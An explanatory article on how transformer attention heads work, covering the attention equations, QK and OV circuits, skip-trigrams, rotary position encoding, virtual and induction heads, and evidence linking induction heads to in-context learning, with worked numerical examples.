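# What attention heads compute, and how attention differs from feedforward pooling in transformers

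## What happens inside one transformer layer?

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences and the standard architecture for large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector. Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. A feedforward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately.

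Only attention heads move information between positions, so a transformer can use context only through them. Simpler ways to combine a sequence of inputs include averaging them or feeding them all into one large feedforward network. How much attention differs from these methods depends on the details of its computation, which can be written in a few lines of algebra.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention so that a translation network would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. On English-to-French translation, models trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The score of the model without attention fell steeply as sentences got longer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani,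 Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then removed the recurrent network, which had processed words one after another, and made attention the only way for information to move between positions.

### From text to vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the prompt "Thanks for all the" as an example in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A tokenizer first splits this text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (Becker-Kahn, 2024) describes how the vocabulary for GPT-style models is built. The procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text as a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rare ones are split into several.

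Each token's number in the vocabulary selects one row of a learned table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's starting vector, with $d$ entries ($d = 512$ in the original transformer). The row for "the" is the same in every text. Attention's weighted sum is the same whatever order the tokens are in, so word order has to be encoded separately. The simplest fix is to add a second vector that represents the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and found that learned ones worked about equally well. Other designs put relative position directly into the attention computation.

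Each position has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every part of every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

### What attention adds

An attention head starts by making three vectors from the stream $x_i$ at each position $i$, using three learned matrices:

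$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

The query $q_i$ represents the information sought for position $i$, the key $k_i$ is compared with other positions' queries, and the value $v_i$ is the information passed on from position $i$. To score position $j$ from position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key (multiply matching entries, add up the products) and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

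$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original model, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in size, and a position whose score is 8 higher than another's gets nearly 3,000 times the weight. Almost all the weight would go to one position, and the gradients used in training would become tiny. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done worse at large $d_k$, but they did not test it separately.

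The sums above run only over positions up to $i$. In practice the model computes all the scores at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and enforces the restriction with a causal mask $M$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

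The softmax works on each row separately, and a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero. The four tokens of "Thanks for all the" give 16 scores, and the mask removes six. "Thanks" can attend only to itself, so its weight there is 1 whatever the vectors are, while "the" can attend to all four tokens. The mask is needed because a language model trains on every position of a text at once. Without it, the position holding "all" could copy the next token, "the", which it is being trained to predict.

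Suppose three visible positions hold the values 9, 3 and 0 (single numbers here, where a head in the original model would have 64 at each position), and the current query matches the first key, giving scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, and the output is $0.787 \times 9 + 0.107 \times 3 + 0.107 \times 0 \approx 7.40$. If only the query changes, so that it matches the second key instead, the large weight moves to the 3 and the output drops to about 3.32, whereas a plain average of the values is 4 in both cases.

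The output in the first case is below 9 because softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. A stronger match brings the output closer to 9. For example, raising the top score from 2 to 5 gives about 8.90.

One head produces one weighted average per position. If "the" needs one thing from "Thanks" and something else from "all", a single average blurs them together, which is the reason Vaswani and colleagues gave for running several heads side by side. Their model had eight, each with its own query, key and value matrices and each working in 64 dimensions. This multi-head attention joins the eight results end to end and multiplies by one more learned matrix, $W^O$, to get back to 512 dimensions:

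$$\text{MultiHead}(X) = [\text{head}_1; \dots; \text{head}_8]\,W^O$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting $W^O$ into eight blocks, one per head, and adding each head's contribution to the residual stream separately gives exactly the same result. They also observed that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it copies from them.

Recent models keep this overall scheme but often change how they compute or store keys and values, mostly to save memory on long texts. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* covers several such designs. His gallery of model architectures lists 36, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, that use some form of latent attention, which compresses the keys and values.

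### The feedforward layer and the prediction

After attention has added its output to the stream, the feedforward layer, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron), takes over:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the original model, $W_1$ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the maximum sets every negative entry to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back down to 512. Each layer has its own matrices and applies the same ones at every position. The MLP's two matrices have about 2.1 million weights, against about 1 million in the four matrices of a self-attention sublayer, so most of a layer's weights are in the part that moves no information between positions. Some researchers treat the MLP as a store of knowledge.

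The MLP's output at "the" depends only on the vector at "the". Attention has already added information from "Thanks", "for" and "all" to that vector, so the MLP can respond to that context.

Writing $X$ for the matrix with one row per position, the whole layer is:

$$O = X + \text{MultiHead}(\text{LayerNorm}(X)), \qquad H = O + \text{FFN}(\text{LayerNorm}(O))$$

LayerNorm makes training more stable by rescaling each position's vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applying a learned stretch and shift. It acts on each vector separately, so it doesn't mix information between positions. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each sublayer. Modern models normalise before it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and some, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean. The layer's output $H$ has the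 same shape as its input $X$, so the next layer can take $H$ as input. The largest GPT-3 model stacks 96 layers.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities, including one for "fish", the continuation that Jurafsky and Martin ask about.

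The model predicts the next token from the vector at "the" alone. Elhage and colleagues considered a model with no layers, only the embedding and the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn how often each token follows the current one. Adding MLPs without attention would not help much, because their only input would be "the" and its position. The model would still make the same prediction for "Thanks for all the" as for any other four-token prompt ending in "the".

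### Three meanings of "feedforward"

In its broadest sense, "feedforward" means that signals never loop back. Becker-Kahn defines a feedforward network as a graph without cycles whose edge weights stay fixed after training. A transformer computing one prediction has no loops either, but attention differs from this definition because a head recomputes the weights between positions for every input. Comparing attention with "feedforward" processing therefore requires a narrower sense of the word, and there are three that are easy to confuse.

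One is the MLP sublayer just described. It does a different job from attention in the same layer and doesn't combine information from different positions, so it makes little sense to ask whether attention is better than the MLP at combining evidence across a text.

Fixed pooling combines positions using weights that do not depend on what those positions contain. The simplest case is a plain average. The weights can also be unequal, for instance larger for recent positions, as long as they are the same for every text.

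The remaining candidate is a fully connected network over the whole input, which joins all the vectors into one long vector and connects every entry to every hidden unit. This network also mixes positions, and its nonlinear units let its output depend on complicated combinations of content, which makes it a much stronger alternative than an average. But it has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a word in position 3 does not automatically carry over to position 30. It also needs an input of fixed length.

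Between fixed pooling and attention there is a halfway house. Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, dropped the query and let a learned function $a$ score each item $h_t$ from its own content:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a(h_t))}{\sum_{m} \exp(a(h_m))}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights depend on content here, but there is only one set of them per sequence, whatever the model is looking for. Going back to the three values, suppose that $a$ gives a score of 2 to the item holding 9 and 0 to the others. Suppose also that keys and scores depend only on content, so that they travel with an item when it moves. The outputs are then:

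| How the positions combine | Query matches the 9 | Query matches the 3 | Query matches the 9, after the 9 and the 0 swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 7.40 | 3.32 | 7.40 |
| Content-weighted pooling, no query | 7.40 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| Fixed weights of 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 by position | 7.40 | 7.40 | 1.28 |
| Plain average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All the rules except the plain average give the same answer in the first column, so a single input is not enough to tell them apart. Moving the content to another position identifies the rule with fixed weights, and changing the query identifies the pooling rule that doesn't use a query.

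Raffel and Ellis compared content-weighted pooling with a plain average on two artificial tasks, adding and multiplying two marked numbers in a long sequence. When lengths varied from 50 to 10,000 steps, the weighted model got 99.9% of additions and 99.4% of multiplications right, compared with 77.4% and 55.5% for the plain average. The weighted model had only about 1% more parameters. When each model trained on sequences of roughly one length, averaging also solved the addition task at every length tested, though more slowly at the longest lengths. Averaging can work because a small network processes each item first and can learn to make the unmarked numbers count for little.

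These tasks suit the method because, as Raffel and Ellis acknowledged, the order of the two numbers doesn't affect the answer. Their model could not distinguish X followed by Y from Y followed by X, so it would not suit a task that depended on order. The markers also show whether each item matters without reference to the others, so a query would have helped little. In an ordinary sentence, a word can matter more to some words than to others. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet", but other words in the sentence don't depend on "keys" in this way. Pooling without a query has to give "keys" the same score for all of them.

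## How does one head choose where to look and what to copy?

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model has to predict the verb when it reaches "cabinet". A head's query at that position can give "keys" a high score, while its queries at other positions give "keys" a low one. The score doesn't determine what information the head copies from "keys". Predicting "are" rather than "is" depends on "keys" being plural, and hardly at all on keys being made of metal. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the equations for a head and showed that different weights control where it attends and what it copies from there.

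### From four matrices to two

With $W^O$ split into one block of rows per head, $W^O_h$, each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in its layer. For one head, write $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. Its contribution at position $i$ is

$$\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W^V\Big) W^O_h = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W^V W^O_h$$

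The scores simplify in the same way, because the query and key matrices only ever appear multiplied together:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W^Q (W^K)^\top$$

With one row of $X$ per position, the whole head is then

$$h(X) = A\,X\,W_{OV}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)$$

The attention pattern $A$ multiplies $X$ from the left, so it mixes positions. $W_{OV}$ multiplies from the right, so it transforms each position's vector separately. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets $A$ the QK circuit and the part that determines what the head copies the OV circuit. (They multiply in the opposite order, which is why the O comes first.)

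A single query or key means little by itself, because multiplying $W^Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W^K$ by that matrix's inverse transpose changes every query and key but leaves the head's behaviour exactly the same. Combining the head's weights into two large product matrices is for analysis only, since running a model that way would be very inefficient.

A head of this form can easily find the largest number in a list. The QK circuit gives larger numbers higher scores, and the OV circuit raises the probability of whichever number the head attends to. If the OV circuit instead raised the probability of the next number up, the head would output the maximum plus one with the same attention pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't fully describe what a head does.

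### Holding the pattern fixed

The head is nonlinear only because $A$ depends on $X$, through both the query-key products and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its input.

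In the earlier example, three positions had values 9, 3 and 0 and scaled scores 2, 0 and 0, and the head's output was 7.40. If every input vector doubles and no LayerNorm undoes the change, the values double. With the attention pattern frozen, the output therefore doubles to 14.80. In an ordinary head, the queries and keys double too, so the scores quadruple to 8, 0 and 0, nearly all the weight goes to the first position, and the output is 17.99.

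Freezing the attention pattern shows exactly how much each attended position contributed to the output on one text. It does not predict what would happen if a word changed, because the unfrozen head would then compute new weights.

### A one-layer model as a set of tables

Elhage and colleagues applied this algebra to models with one attention layer and no MLPs, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. They left LayerNorm and biases out of the equations. Position information entered only the queries and keys.

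Let $T$ have one row per position, with a 1 in the column for that position's token and zeros elsewhere. $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. The stream starts as $TW_E$, the heads add to it, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\text{logits} = T\,W_E W_U + \sum_h A^h\, T\, \big(W_E W_{OV}^h W_U\big)$$

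Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term is one route from the input tokens to the prediction. The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. It contains no attention pattern, so it can use only the current token. It amounts to a table of adjacent pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The table may not match the true frequencies of pairs, because the heads also account for some of them.

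In each head's term, the matrix in brackets is a table with a row for every token the head might attend to and a column for every possible next token. A second table, $W_E W_{QK}^h W_E^\top$, gives the score between every current token and every earlier one, ignoring position. Together, the two tables give rules of the form "source ... current, next", meaning that if the source token came earlier and the model is now at the current token, the head changes the logit of the next token. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams. In one of their examples, "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token raise the logit of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

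Many of the largest entries were for copying. The name "Ralph" with a space in front is usually a single token, but at the start of a paragraph, with no space, it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and made "alph" more likely as the next token.

### Why "keep" also raises "in bay"

Suppose one head implements both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Attending to "keep" changes a possible next token's logit by the attention weight from the current token to "keep" times the OV table's entry for "keep" and that next token. The current token affects only the attention weight, and the next token affects only the table entry.

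To raise "mind" after "in", the entry for "keep" and "mind" has to be positive. To raise "bay" after "at", the entry for "keep" and "bay" has to be positive too. Attention weights are always positive, so the head also raises "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". With OV entries of 4 for "mind" and 8 for "bay", the effects might be:

| Current token | Attention weight on "keep" | Effect on "mind" | Effect on "bay" |
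|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | +2 | +4 |
| at | 0.25 | +1 | +2 |

The two correct phrases each gain 2, while "keep in bay" gains 4. Whatever numbers we choose, the two wrong effects cannot both be small, because their product always equals the product of the two correct ones.

Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and found them often, though they thought sharing one head was probably worthwhile overall. The direct path could partly correct the error by making "bay" less likely after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier.

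Two heads together can avoid the error completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes a small model that learned many skip-trigrams with the same source token and reached zero loss with two heads. In this example, the first head attends from the current token to itself and raises "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at", as if "keep" had appeared. If "keep" is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, cancelling it. The trained models were messier, with each head handling a share of the skip-trigrams.

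The second head shows that reading rules off the tables can mislead. Its OV entries for "keep" are all zero, so a search for large entries would miss this head, yet it is the reason "keep" has any effect.

The softmax causes a similar difficulty. Because the weights sum to one, attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If "keep" has a score of 5 and 19 other tokens have 0, "keep" gets 89% of the weight. Adding one token with a score of 10 cuts that share to 0.7%, so the rule has almost no effect. A skip-trigram involves only three tokens, so it can't represent this dependence on the other scores.

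Some one-layer models compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose the first token is *a* or *b*, the second is *c* or *d*, and the third is always the same. The correct next token is T after *ac* and *bd*, and F after *ad* and *bc*. Skip-trigrams add one number for the first token and one for the second, so the totals for *ac* and *bd* add up to the same number as the totals for *ad* and *bc*. This means *ac* and *bd* can't both favour T while *ad* and *bc* both favour F. Two attention heads can produce the correct answers. One gives *b* a very high score but writes nothing from it, so it reads the second token only in texts that begin with *a*. The other does the same with *a* and *b* exchanged.

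The path expansion is exact for the simplified model, but reading it as a set of skip-trigrams is an approximation. The accuracy of that approximation depends on which tokens tend to occur together in real text, so it can't be judged from the weights alone.

### A test for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for a single measure of whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The combination might be several spellings of one word, or plural words weighted against singular ones.

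*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the score as

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score is near 0. The calculation takes little compute because $PQ$ and $QP$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a matrix with 64 rows can be used instead of one with 50,000.

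By this test, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied to a significant degree. They reached the same conclusion by inspecting the tables by hand.

A high score still does not prove that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table, where the rows are attended tokens and the columns are next tokens:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

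Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum score. But attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here $4 - 1 = 3$, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

What counts as copying is also somewhat unclear. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that carried over gender, number or tense from nearby words without reproducing the words. An example would be a head that passes on the fact that "keys" is plural, but not the word itself.

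Eigenvalues are harder to interpret in the QK circuit. In a one-layer model with two heads, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* found a QK score of −0.65 for one head and described its attention as inhibitory overall. That description seems too strong, because softmax weights are never negative and so the QK circuit cannot subtract anything. A negative score suggests that vectors tend to match poorly with themselves, which moves attention elsewhere.

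Counting negative eigenvalues is even less informative, because training affects their sizes but not their number. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined 9,512 heads in 14 models. He averaged each head's QK matrix with its transpose, which keeps only the part that determines how a vector scores against itself. In every head, half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. He proved that this follows from the way queries and keys are built, for almost any weights, as long as the head dimension is at most half the width of the residual stream. Since every head has negative eigenvalues, their presence alone doesn't support another researcher's suggestion that they made one GPT-2 head suppress itself.

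### What a small head can carry

In a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64 because it maps through the head's 64 dimensions. The OV circuit can therefore pass on at most 64 independent numbers from an attended position, and it discards any other information there.

The bottleneck also lets many heads share one stream by reading from and writing to different parts of it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found hints that the heads in a language model involved in attending to the previous token read from distinct subspaces and wrote to slightly less distinct ones, though the effects were very weak.

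The limit is less strict for the QK circuit, because the softmax comes after it. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) gives a construction for output scores that also works for attention scores. Applied to attention, it places each token at a different point on a circle and uses that point as both query and key. Each token then scores highest with itself, so two dimensions are enough, in principle, to match any number of tokens. The scores must be very precise, though. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, a token's score with itself is only about 0.00002 higher than its score with a neighbour, and the head would have to multiply the scores by about 250,000 to separate the two clearly. Extra dimensions make this much easier.

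Wong mainly studied how attention layers store facts, and one of his examples needs no selective attention. A single head gives a name and a relation a weight of one half each. Its OV table adds 4 to "Singapore" for Bernard, 4 to "Malaysia" for Colin and nothing for Astrid. It also adds 2 to "Singapore" for "born in" and 2 to "Malaysia" for "lives in". After weighting, "Bernard lives in" gives Singapore 2 and Malaysia 1, so the model correctly answers Singapore. It also gets the other five combinations right. The head here just averages its inputs and applies a well-chosen linear map.

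Wong then trained very small attention layers, with at most four heads and six dimensions, on random databases of up to 200 facts. Across 3,947 pairings of a layer with a database, increasing the value dimension generally improved recall more than increasing the query-key dimension, although a larger query-key dimension helped when the value dimension was small. At a fixed number of parameters, layers with a larger value dimension and a smaller query-key dimension did better. This fits the idea that the OV circuit holds the facts while the QK circuit only selects among them. The pattern may not hold for ordinary language, where finding the right word is often the hard part.

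### Position and rotary encoding

When a model adds position vectors to its inputs, the QK circuit can fairly be described as one matrix for all positions. O'Desky expands the score into four terms, for content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The matrix that compares content is the same at every distance.

Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let the angle be $i\theta$ for a query at position $i$ and $j\theta$ for a key at position $j$. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the short derivation. Undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves a single rotation by the difference, so the score depends only on relative position:

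$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\, W^Q R_{j-i}\, (W^K)^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $R_{j-i}$ rotates each pair by its own $\theta$ times $j - i$. The rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so there is a different QK matrix for every distance. In the fastest pair, $\theta$ is usually 1 radian, and a query and key that match perfectly in that pair contribute 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.42 at distance two. In the slowest pair of a 64-dimensional head, the same match still contributes 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. The same two words can therefore have a high score at one distance and a low score at another, which a single token-by-token table can't show. For rotary models, O'Desky's survey used the matrix for distance zero.

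*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) returns to one matrix per head, revising an earlier method that needed position-specific matrices. It moves the rotation out of the matrix and into the input vectors, which requires undoing the query and key projections accurately. This was possible in the models studied. The change simplifies the calculations, but the inputs now depend on position. The OV circuit is unaffected because rotary encoding doesn't change the values.

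### What "understanding" means here

Elhage and colleagues claimed to understand their one-layer models in the limited sense that one can understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or know what it means to query a large database. In their view there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but nobody could hold billions of table entries in mind. Even this claim is a little too strong, because tokens compete in the softmax, so the role of one entry can depend on many others.

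*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sets a stricter standard for explanations by using them to prove bounds on model performance. It splits one-layer, one-head models into the same QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path, and uses these parts in the proofs. If an explanation left out something important, such as a token that draws attention away from the right one, the bound would be weak or the proof would fail.

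In deeper models, earlier heads and MLPs change the vectors that a later head's QK circuit acts on, so tables of raw tokens no longer describe that circuit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in these models through interactions between features, which are directions in a model's vectors that represent recognisable properties.

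## How do heads in different layers work together?

A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. Suppose the first layer has one head, with attention pattern $A^1$ and OV matrix $W^1_{OV}$ (the superscripts are layer numbers), and ignore LayerNorm and the MLP. If $X$ holds the original embeddings, the second-layer head's input is

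$$X + A^1 X W^1_{OV}$$

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways the added term can affect the later head. In Q-composition, it changes the queries, and so which keys they match. In K-composition, it changes the keys, so the later head can attend to a position based on information that the earlier head moved there. In V-composition, it changes the values, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved once. A pair of heads can compose in more than one of these ways at once.

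### Virtual heads

V-composition is the easiest to analyse. The part of the later head's output that came through the earlier head is

$$A^2 \big(A^1 X W^1_{OV}\big) W^2_{OV} = (A^2 A^1)\, X\, (W^1_{OV} W^2_{OV})$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head, with $A^2A^1$ as its attention pattern and $W^1_{OV}W^2_{OV}$ as its OV matrix. The rows of $A^2A^1$ sum to one, as they do in a real head. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. If both heads put 0.9 of their weight on the previous token, the virtual head puts at least 0.81 on the token two back. Two layers of 12 heads contain 144 such pairs, so virtual heads could in principle perform many tasks too small to justify a whole head, such as passing on the tense of an earlier verb.

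Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a combined head in this way. With K-composition, the later head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ gains the term (before scaling)

$$x_i W^2_{QK} \Big(\sum_m A^1_{jm}\, x_m W^1_{OV}\Big)^{\top}$$

A first-layer head scores $j$ using only the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and their positions. A later head's score for $j$ also depends on the tokens at other positions $m$ that the earlier head attended to from $j$. This extra term goes through the softmax, so it changes where the later head attends.

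### The induction head, step by step

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and the current token is A again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, a tokenizer might split "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". After one mention of the name, an induction head can predict "leys" when "urs" appears again.

On the sequence A B C A, the computation goes as follows:

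1. At the position of B, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the stream. The stream at B now represents both "B" and "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the query of a second-layer head represents A. Its keys depend on the "preceded by" information, so the key at B matches.
3. The second-layer head's OV circuit copies the attended token itself, which raises the logit of B.

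| Position | Token | Preceded by | Matches the query from the second A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The first A doesn't match, because the head compares the query with the token before each position and ignores the token at that position. With a perfect previous-token head, the relevant part of the score is

$$x_i\, W^2_{QK} (W^1_{OV})^\top x_{j-1}^\top$$

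which needs to be large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. If the match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, B gets 99% of the weight in this four-token text, but only 45% in a text of 500 tokens. A head that works in long texts therefore needs a larger gap. When there is no earlier match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special start token and did nothing.

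A standard one-layer model can't do this, because the key at B depends only on B and its position. Its copying heads can only attend to earlier tokens that plausibly follow A in general, like " Ralph" after "R", whereas an induction head uses what followed A in this text.

An induction head can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The later head uses that position to form a query for the next position, where B is. This only works in models that put position information into the residual stream.

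### Checks in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In one of several tests of their explanation, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that it could not rely on which words tend to follow which in ordinary text. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

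The explanation can also be checked against the weights. If it is right, the OV circuit and the K-composition term above should both map tokens to themselves. Both scored strongly positive on the eigenvalue test for copying in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because the size of a composition term does not determine the sign of its eigenvalues.

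Another check measured how much virtual heads matter, using a series of runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to prediction is left.
3. Run it with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The heads computed these from the embeddings alone, so this run includes every path through one head.
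4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of paths of that length. Paths through two heads contributed little, and among single heads, those in the second layer looked most worth studying. The procedure keeps attention patterns fixed, so it removes only V-composition. An induction head therefore counts as a path through one head, even though its attention pattern depends on the previous-token head.

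Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of which heads compose. They had measured composition by the Frobenius norm of a product of the two heads' matrices (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), relative to the norms of the separate matrices. To save computation, their software reordered the product. Reordering leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the norm. For example, if

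$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $PQ$ is all zeros while $QP$ equals $P$. The original diagram showed only K-composition, and only with one first-layer head. In the corrected version that head is still important, but there is more composition overall. In particular, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the minimal two-head circuit is a simplification even in this small model.

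### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples or patterns in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured it by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

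Here $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. (Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, but later studies mostly use this one.)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models over the course of training and measured in-context learning as the average loss at token 50 minus the average loss at token 500. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and not much in-context learning.

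The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at predicting the "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

A shared cause could explain the timing. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might be learning at this stage to compose layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that each head's key at position $j$ mixes in the key from the position before:

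$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The key at B now contains information about A, so no earlier head has to supply it. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, though other mechanisms could contribute in larger models.

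The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablations that removed one head at a time. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction from token 50 to token 500. The paper had no ablations for its full-scale models, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational.

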